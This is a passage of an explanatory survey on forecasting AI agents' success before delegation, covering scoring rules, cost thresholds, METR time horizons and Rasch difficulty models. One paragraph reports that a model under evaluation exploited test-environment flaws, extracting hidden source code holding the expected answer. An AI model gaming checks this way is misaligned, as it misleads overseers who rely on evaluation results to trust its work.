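# Predicting before delegation whether an AI agent will succeed on a specific task

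## What a forecast of success is, and how it is scored

AI agents are programs, built around language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as repairing software, searching the web, and processing refunds. They can fail, and a failure has consequences even when someone catches it. Anyone about to hand a task to an agent therefore needs to forecast how likely the agent is to succeed at that task. Benchmarks, the standard collections of test tasks, instead measure how often an agent succeeds across the whole collection.

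*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer deciding whether to give a coding agent a bug in an authentication service. Suppose she knows that the agent solved 60% of the tasks on a benchmark of similar bugs. That score is equally consistent with an agent that has a 60% chance of fixing every bug and one that always fixes six bugs in ten and never fixes the other four. Examining her bug could make her nearly certain of the outcome if the agent fails on a recognisable kind of bug, but she would learn nothing more from it if every bug had the same chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmark accuracy because it does not distinguish predictable failure from random failure at the same rate.

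Some evidence suggests that much of the outcome depends on the particular task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, with repeated attempts at the same task. In 83% of system-task pairs, every attempt had the same outcome. A model that predicts success from task length alone, and treats attempts as independent, would predict about 60%. So the outcome depends on something about the pair besides the task's length, which a better forecast might take into account.

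Average pass rates also become outdated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from real repositories.

### Agents, runs and success

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop until the task ends. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) counts 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. By this count, the same model in a new scaffold is a new agent, and a forecast for the old agent may not hold for the new one. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Because a model's output varies between runs, an agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. A forecast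 therefore estimates the probability that a particular agent will complete a particular task on a given run.

What counts as success depends on the judge. Automated tests usually decide on coding benchmarks, while in a working project the decision falls to a reviewer, who is harder to satisfy. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the Berkeley research non-profit METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. The agents could not revise their patches after feedback, whereas a human contributor would. Even so, a 60% chance of passing the tests could mean about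 a 30% chance of satisfying the reviewer.

The tests can be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct fixes because they require details missing from the instructions, and others accept incomplete fixes. A forecaster who learns from these results is partly learning to predict the tests' errors rather than whether the agent's fix is correct.

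The engineer can ask for an estimate before, during or after the run. Before the run, the evidence is the bug report and the existing code. During the run, it also includes a record of what the agent has tried, and afterwards, the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues write the probability at every stage as P(success | I), where I is the information available at that moment. For a run under way, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the chance that the whole run succeeds, given its history so far. The chance that the latest step was correct would be a poor substitute, because a long task can be done in many ways and only the final result shows whether the agent's approach worked.

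A forecast is a probability of success stated before the agent has finished. An estimate made afterwards is a review of finished work. In the engineer's case, the patch failed, although the model had estimated its chance of success at 72% before the run, 78% midway and 92% once the patch was complete.

### Calibration and discrimination

Tasks with a 72% forecast of success should fail 28% of the time, so one failed patch doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Scoring requires many forecasts, and it can measure two different things.

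In an invented example, an agent tries to fix twenty bugs and fixes twelve. Ann gives every bug a 60% chance of being fixed. Ben gives ten bugs a 90% chance, and the agent fixes nine of them. He gives the other ten a 30% chance, and the agent fixes three. Carla uses the same two groups as Ben but is far too hopeful, giving 95% to the first group and 85% to the second.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Ann is perfectly calibrated because the agent fixes 60% of the bugs she put at 60%, and Ben is perfectly calibrated too. Carla is not, because the agent fixes 30% of the bugs she put at 85%. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we group the forecasts into bins, find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin.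 Ann and Ben each have an error of 0, and Carla has an error of ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.30.

But Ann's forecasts are useless for choosing among the bugs, because they are all the same. They lack discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with half credit for ties (*Agentic Self-Awareness*, 2026). Twelve successes and eight failures make 96 pairs. Ben gave nine successes 90% and seven failures 30%, so he ranked 9 × 7 = 63 pairs correctly. He tied on 30 pairs: nine where both bugs had 90% and 21 where both had 30%. He ranked the other three pairs backwards. His AUC is therefore (63 + 15)/96 = 0.81. Ann tied on all 96 pairs, so her AUC is 0.5, the same as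 random guessing. Carla ranked the bugs in the same order as Ben and also gets 0.81, because the AUC ignores the size of the forecasts. The AUC can also make a forecaster look better than they are when strong and weak agents are pooled, since knowing which agent is strong raises it even for a forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. For Ann:

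(12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) / 20 = (1.92 + 2.88) / 20 = 0.24

The ten bugs Ben put at 90% contribute 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.90, and the ten he put at 30% contribute 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3² = 2.10, so his score is 3.00/20 = 0.15. Carla's score is 0.30, which is worse than Ann's even though Carla knows more about the bugs.

A Brier score means little without a baseline. Someone who always states the overall success rate b will score b(1 − b), which is 0.24 when the agent succeeds 60% of the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. A score of 0.10 would be excellent on Ann's bugs but slightly worse than the baseline on a set where the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

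The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true chance of success is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily, and the penalty has no upper limit. Nguyen and Fithian use both.

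Carla's fault is easy to repair, but Ann's is not. After enough results, anyone can read Carla's 95% as 90% and her 85% as 30%, and recover Ben's forecasts. Ann gives every bug the same forecast, so relabelling it cannot sort the bugs. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches, and a simple statistical rescaling cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But a rescaling that keeps the order does not change the AUC, which was 0.58. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent releases, while discrimination on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, had not. The models rated their confidence after finishing, so this result is more about review than forecasting.

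Small samples make all of these numbers imprecise. Kaddour and colleagues report an AUC of 0.62 for the same GPT model's pre-run estimates on 100 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.75, which is quite useful.

### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose success is worth V to the engineer, failure costs her L, and running the agent and checking its work costs c either way. With a probability p of success, the expected value of delegating is

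pV − (1 − p)L − c

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a worker's utility the same form. If leaving the bug alone is worth zero, she should delegate when the expression is positive. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + c, and so

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

Let V be $100 and c be $20. If the bug is in an internal tool and a bad patch costs $30 to undo, the threshold is 50/130, or 0.38. If the bug is in the login system and a bad patch costs $400, the threshold is 420/500, or 0.84. At a forecast of 0.6, delegating has an expected value of $28 for the internal tool and minus $120 for the login system, so it is worthwhile only for the internal tool.

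*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds of this kind for physicians, who must often treat without knowing whether the patient has the disease. When the probability of disease falls between the two, the best course is to order a further test. Delegation has a similar middle band, where putting more effort into the forecast makes sense. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out the general rule for automated decisions and noted that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, the engineer with the login bug should keep the task even though her agent will probably succeed.

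Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different baselines. In his example, a widely used loan dataset lists a loss for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. For delegation, the baseline is what would happen if the agent did not get the task. If a colleague would otherwise fix the bug, the expected value of delegating must exceed the net value of the colleague's work instead of zero, so the threshold rises.

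Checking adds to c but can lower L. Suppose the engineer spends another $20 on a careful review of the login patch that catches enough faults to lower the expected cost of a failure from $400 to $30. The threshold falls from 0.84 to 70/130, or about 0.54, so the forecast of 0.6 is now high enough to justify delegation.

The three forecasters can now face the same twenty bugs with money at stake, each delegating whenever the forecast exceeds the threshold.

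| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Result if L = $30 | Result if L = $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (60% for all) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $560 | $0 |
| Ben (90% or 30%) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | $670 | $300 |
| Carla (95% or 85%) | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 | $560 | −$2,400 |

Ann delegates every bug when a failure does little harm and none when it does a lot. Carla's forecast of 85% is just above the threshold of 0.84, so she delegates all twenty bugs in both settings. The eight failures outweigh her gains in the setting where failure does more harm. In the other setting, her miscalibration hurts her results no more than Ann's lack of discrimination hurts Ann's.

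An error in a forecast changes the decision only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, yet the Brier score has no threshold in it. Nguyen and Fithian explain the connection. Suppose that, for a threshold q, each failure with a forecast above q gets a penalty of q, and each success with a forecast below q gets a penalty of 1 − q. When q is the engineer's own threshold, these penalties are proportional to her real losses, L + c for a wasted delegation and V − c for a missed one. Twice the average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is the Brier score. It therefore suits a forecaster whose users have many different stakes, while someone who knows her own threshold may do better to score forecasts at that threshold alone.

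The threshold can also be written as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, which gives (L + c)/(V − c). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man whose threshold for accepting a prostate biopsy is a 20% risk of cancer, or odds of one to four. He implicitly counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Most statistical models of agent success use the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), called the log-odds. It runs from minus to plus infinity, with zero at 50%, so a model can add and subtract effects without producing an impossible probability. Each unit added to the log-odds (in natural logarithms) raises the probability by less as it nears 100%, from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%.

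All of this takes p as given, and there are five main views about where to get it. The first is to estimate it from the time the task would take a skilled person, on the grounds that agents fail more often as tasks grow longer. The second comes from psychometrics, the theory behind school and aptitude tests. It uses past results to fit an ability to each agent and a difficulty to each task, then calculates the chance of success from the gap between them. The third comes from people who build routers, programs that decide which model, agent or person gets a task. They train a predictor on earlier outcomes and judge it by the assignments it leads to. The fourth is to ask the agent, which can read the task and may have some usable sense of its own limits. The fifth, favored by some researchers, is to let the agent begin, on the view that its first few steps are better evidence than anything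 available beforehand.

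## The view that task length predicts success

Forecasting from task length takes very little information. The engineer estimates from the bug report how long the bug would take a skilled person, then combines that estimate with one or two numbers measured for the agent on other tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the method at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and found that the logarithm of human working time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates. Their tasks ran from one second to 30 hours, though, and almost any measure of size would predict well over so wide a range. Length will probably predict success less well among bugs that all take between ten minutes and an hour.

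### From timed people to a probability

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, most of these professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed.

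A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people finish in 40 and 160 minutes and a third gives up, the length is √(40 × 160) = 80 minutes, whereas the ordinary mean would be 100. The geometric mean suits working times, which spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, and it predicted the agents' results better. Kwa and colleagues ignored failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made quitting early worthwhile. Ignoring those attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the attempts at them succeeded.

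Each agent then makes about eight runs at every task, and each run counts as a success or a failure. For each agent separately, a logistic regression finds the two numbers h and β that best fit its results in

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. Tasks from a family of n similar ones get a weight of 1/√n, so that a large family doesn't dominate the fit. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls away on either side.

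The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon (h) of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. On a 30-minute task (t), an 80% chance means odds of 4, and h/t is also 4, so β is 1 and the odds of success equal h/t. The odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, on a 1-hour task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on an 8-hour task.

The time t is how long the task would take a skilled newcomer. Kwa and colleagues tried the method on issues from their own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and no agent completed it in about 30 runs. With a slope of 1, o1's horizon of 39 minutes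 would give it an 89% chance of completing a 5-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a 93-minute one. An engineer who knows her code well could easily overestimate an agent's chance of success if she entered her own time.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already come. If it gets through one hour of work with probability s, it gets through two with probability s² and through t hours with probability s^t. Setting the chance at the horizon h to one half gives

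p = 0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success.

Ord reasons that a task may be a chain of steps that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from a failed step. How finely we divide the chain makes no difference, so an agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row. The logistic curve has no such mechanism behind it and assumes only that each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor, which is 2 in the example.

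| Length of task | Logistic curve (h = 2 hours, β = 1) | Constant risk (h = 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The curves stay within about four percentage points of each other for tasks up to two hours and then separate, so the choice between them matters most when the agent is unlikely to succeed. Suppose fixing an 8-hour bug is worth $600 to the engineer, undoing a bad patch costs $30, and running the agent and checking its work costs another $30. By the rule for delegation, she should hand the bug over if the chance of success is above 60/630, or about 10%. The attempt gains an average of $66 under the logistic curve but loses $21 under Ord's.

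If we read the logistic curve as a process in time, the risk of failure per minute must fall as the work goes on. In the example, it is half as high at the two-hour mark as at the start. Agents might become less likely to fail as they work, but Ord points out that the curve could also arise because some tasks are riskier per minute than others. If an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest, its 50% horizon across all tasks is about 1.5 hours. A single half-life of 1.5 hours would give an 8-hour task a 2.5% chance of success, but the true average is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the safer tasks. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds of task apart should therefore say 25%, while one who can should say 50% for the safer kind and almost zero for the riskier kind.

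Ord fitted his curve to six agents and judged that it did about as well overall as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. He left a formal comparison to others. If the risk of failure is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, or 0.17 to 0.25 of the 50% horizon. This is evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but the risk could still be constant within each task and differ between tasks. In a research note of March 2026, METR also tried a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's as a special case and lets the risk rise or fall over time. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen task families about as well as the logistic curve did.

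### Why one horizon is not enough

News reports usually give only the 50% horizon, but the chance of success on a given task also depends on the slope. The table below shows the chances that the logistic formula gives for pairs of horizons measured by METR. Ord quotes the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes those for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March note and are based on a larger set of tasks.

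| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 84% | 60% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 86% | 66% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 91% | 81% | 56% |

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 1.5 times as long as o3's, but GPT-5 is only two percentage points more likely to succeed on a 15-minute task. The ranking of two agents can even reverse between the 50% and 80% horizons. According to tdo, Grok 4's 50% horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes was longer than o3's, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon of any model before GPT-5. Grok 4 was therefore the better choice for long tasks with low odds of success, and o3 was better for short tasks that had to succeed.

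Someone who knew only that Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, and assumed a slope of 1, would give it a 92% chance of succeeding on a 1-hour task. Using the model's own fitted slope lowers the forecast to 81%. The engineer's threshold for a bug in the login system was 84%, so the engineer would delegate the bug under the first forecast but not under the second.

The slope is hard to measure, however. In its note, METR attributes much of the difficulty to very short tasks, on which the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. If the agent succeeds at only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the penalty is so large that the best fit is a flatter curve overall. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled,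 to over 2 hours.

METR therefore tried a single slope for all models, and this curve predicted results on unseen task families better than any other in the note. It puts Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons at about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes. That implies about an 85% chance of success on a 1-hour task, just above the engineer's threshold. A forecaster should probably use the shared slope and treat a decision this close as undecided.

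Even a perfect curve would give only the average success rate for tasks of a given length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is around its horizon, and always failed at another third.

### Current figures and how firm they are

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones than the earlier set had, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that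 this length doubles every 3.6 months. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 1, an agent's predicted chance of success on an 8-hour task would be 83%, compared with 20% for the agent with a 2-hour horizon in the example. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best agent of seven months ago had about a quarter of the current best agent's horizon.

The figures in the table come from an older, smaller set of tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the lengths across all 228 tasks come from an expert's judgement. With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, to 3.5 minutes.

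On 3 March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes from its regression. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 still had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The corresponding range of success chances is less extreme. With the slope held fixed, the chance of success on an 8-hour task is 44% if the horizon is 5.3 hours and 78% if it is 66 hours.

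The interval is so wide because no task in the set was longer than 30 hours and recent models failed few of the tasks, which left little data for estimating the far end of the curve. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. A handful of tasks could also change the result. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes five research-engineering tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

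Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty. METR estimates in its note that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

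By contrast, when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for people who tried the tasks and failed, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation in the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any individual horizon estimate, but someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs the individual estimate.

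The engineer's estimate of the task's length is at least as weak a point. If she is as accurate as METR's experts, a bug that she puts at 1 hour could easily take a newcomer from 15 minutes to 4 hours. The predicted chance of success for the agent with the 2-hour horizon is 89% at 15 minutes and 33% at 4 hours.

Cheating is a more recent problem. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the test environment more often than it had caught any public model run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs (METR, 2026). If some cheating runs are counted as successes, they mislead a forecaster just as broken tests do.

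### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curves, whatever their slope, assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in their reanalysis. As a baseline they took the logistic curve with a shared slope,

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

in which each AI system has its own α and all share β. Their Model 1 replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve, the same for every system, that may bend but never goes down. The results then determine how difficulty rises with length.

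Model 2 also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It gives each task a difficulty θ, and the log-odds become α − βθ. The difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus an effect shared by the task's family plus a remainder specific to the task. Models of this kind belong to item response theory, a branch of psychometrics. Model 2 treats repeated runs of one task as partly redundant evidence. For a new task whose family and remainder are unknown, the forecast averages over the difficulties that a task of that length might have.

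Averaging over tasks of the same length makes the forecast more cautious. Suppose an agent has log-odds of 2 on a typical task of some length, an 88% chance of success. If half the tasks of that length have log-odds of 0 and half have 4, its chances are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. A forecaster who treated every task as typical would overestimate the agent's success rate by 14 points.

The fitted curve f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a longer task is hardly any harder for an AI system. Elsewhere the curve is close to a straight line. For an agent with a 10-minute horizon, a straight line with a slope of 1 would predict a 71% chance of success on a 4-minute task and 40% on a 15-minute task, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicts similar chances for both. The flat range also means that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less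 improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

One possible cause is overhead. In recordings Kwa and colleagues made, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This lengthens a task without making it harder, and it matters less as tasks grow longer.

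To test whether the bend improves forecasts, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. Both models beat the baseline on all 12 measures: the Brier score, the log score, and scores at thresholds of 50% and 80%, each under three ways of weighting the families. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the time of GPT-4. The three curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the correction does little to improve an engineer's forecast for a current agent on a task that takes hours.

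The result still matters for current agents because their horizons now extend to task lengths with less evidence. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again or become steeper, and a model built on a straight line would not show the change.

### Inferring length from results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimate human time from task difficulty. They use the successes and failures of many models on several benchmarks to fit an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, without using human times. Then they use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into minutes. On those tasks, a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation, and each unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26.

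The conversion carried over fairly well to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded fastest human solving times. The inferred time was between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks. That figure excludes challenges that no model solved, whose difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

BRIDGE can estimate how long a benchmark's tasks take humans without paying anyone to do them, but it needs results on a task to infer its length, and the engineer has none for a new bug. She could ask a language model to estimate the time from the bug report. Liu and colleagues also tested this approach, using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they would take. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues much like the engineer's bug, their estimates were too close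 together to separate the longer tasks well.

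## The view that past results reveal ability and difficulty

The time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at some of METR's tasks near its time horizon and always failed at others. Psychometrics instead infers difficulty and ability from past results. A task counts as hard if most agents fail it, however long a person would need, and an agent counts as able if it completes hard tasks.

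### A scale from reading tests

In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know whether extra teaching had helped poor readers in the long run. The mathematician Georg Rasch had results for 125 former pupils. They had read aloud from harder texts as they improved, so he could not directly compare their error counts from different years. As Wright recounts in *Ben Wright's FOREWORD to Probabilistic Models*, about 500 schoolchildren then each read two or three of the texts, and Rasch used their errors to place all the texts on one scale of difficulty.

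He soon extended the idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, set the odds of a correct answer equal to one number for the person multiplied by another for the question. Taking logarithms turns this into the Rasch model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = A − D, or p = σ(A − D)

Here A is the ability of the test-taker, D is the difficulty of the question, and σ turns log-odds into a probability, as before. An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of completing a task of difficulty 0, because σ(1) = 0.73. Its chance is 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

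METR's curve with a shared slope has the same form as the Rasch model, with β log h as the ability and β log t as the difficulty D. But METR gets t by timing people, while the Rasch model estimates D from the agents' results.

A single ability score works only if the tasks draw on the same skill. The Danish military's intelligence test did not fit Rasch's model, and Rasch noticed that it mixed groups of questions on quite different subjects. The military psychologists replaced it with four separate tests, each of which had to fit the model on its own. Agents may also need several ability scores instead of one.

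### Fitting the scores

The data form a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. Suppose 40 agents have each fixed exactly one of two bugs, X and Y: 30 fixed X and 10 fixed Y. For an agent of ability A, the chance of fixing only X divided by the chance of fixing only Y is

e^(A − D_X) / e^(A − D_Y) = e^(D_Y − D_X)

The ability cancels out, so the ratio of 30 to 10 implies that Y is about log 3, or 1.1 units, harder than X, whether the 40 agents were strong or weak. Rasch proved that, in general, we can estimate the difficulties without knowing the abilities by using each test-taker's total score instead. We can also estimate the abilities without knowing the difficulties by using the total for each question.

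A program often fits all the scores together by choosing the ones that make the whole table most probable. At the best fit, each agent's predicted number of successes equals its actual number. Suppose an agent has tried three bugs, of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, and fixed two. Its ability must be 0.8, because its chances of fixing them are then 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2. A second agent has also fixed two of its three bugs, but they had difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, so its ability is 2.8. Both agents have a pass rate of 67%, yet on a bug of difficulty 2 the first has a 23% chance of success and the second has a 69% chance.

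A task that every agent has failed would have an infinite estimated difficulty. Many fits avoid this with a prior, a mild assumption that extreme values are rare.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, fitted the model to current agents. They inserted security flaws into real open-source projects to make 250 tasks. The agent has to find and repair the flaws without breaking the software, and its instructions don't say what the flaws are or where to look. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task, 11,000 runs in all. The agents fell into three tiers, with Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at the top. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chances of success are 77%, 61% and 42% for the three tiers. Those figures put the tiers' abilities 1.21 above, 0.45 above and 0.32 below the median difficulty, and the model then gives their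 chances on any other task:

| Difficulty of the task | Top tier | Middle tier | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the median | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Median | 77% | 61% | 42% |
| 2 units above the median | 31% | 17% | 9% |

The choice of agent matters most on the median task, where 35 points separate the top tier from the lower one, compared with 12 points on the easier task. Because every agent tried every task, ranking the agents by ability gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate. The fit adds a common scale for agents and tasks. On that scale, 66 of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent would probably fail any given one of them on a single run.

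Krsteski and Meyer note that a task's fitted difficulty may also reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict the tests are, and noise, so a high value doesn't always mean that the work is hard. Some of the "hardest" tasks on SWE-Bench Pro may just have faulty tests. Krsteski and Meyer's Rasch fit has an AUC of 0.937, but that figure is for agent-task pairs whose results were already in the table.

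The engineer's bug is not in any table. The plain model estimates D only from attempts at the task itself, so it cannot distinguish between untried tasks. At best, it can average over the difficulties of earlier tasks, which gives every new bug the same forecast, as Ann did.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by predicting D from a description of the task. It uses public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of work at a command line. In GSO, the agent must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

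They first fit an ordinary Rasch model and freeze the difficulties. Then they describe each task by a list of numbers, f, and find the weights w and constant c that minimise

Σ (D − w·f − c)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the fitted difficulties. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This method is ridge regression. Without the penalty, the regression could match the known tasks perfectly and still predict new ones badly, because some descriptions contain more numbers than the benchmark has tasks.

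The numbers come from an embedding and a set of 15 ratings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a language model. To get it, Ge and colleagues give an open-weight model the task and its reference solution, ask how difficult the task would be for a coding agent, and record the model's internal state instead of its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 12 of the ratings, including how much specialised knowledge the task needs, how complex the debugging is likely to be, and whether the description hints at the solution. An agent running on GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates its size, the complexity of its programming languages, and how localised the fix is likely to be.

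In an invented example with just two ratings, the regression might give

D = 0.5 × debugging + 0.3 × knowledge − 2

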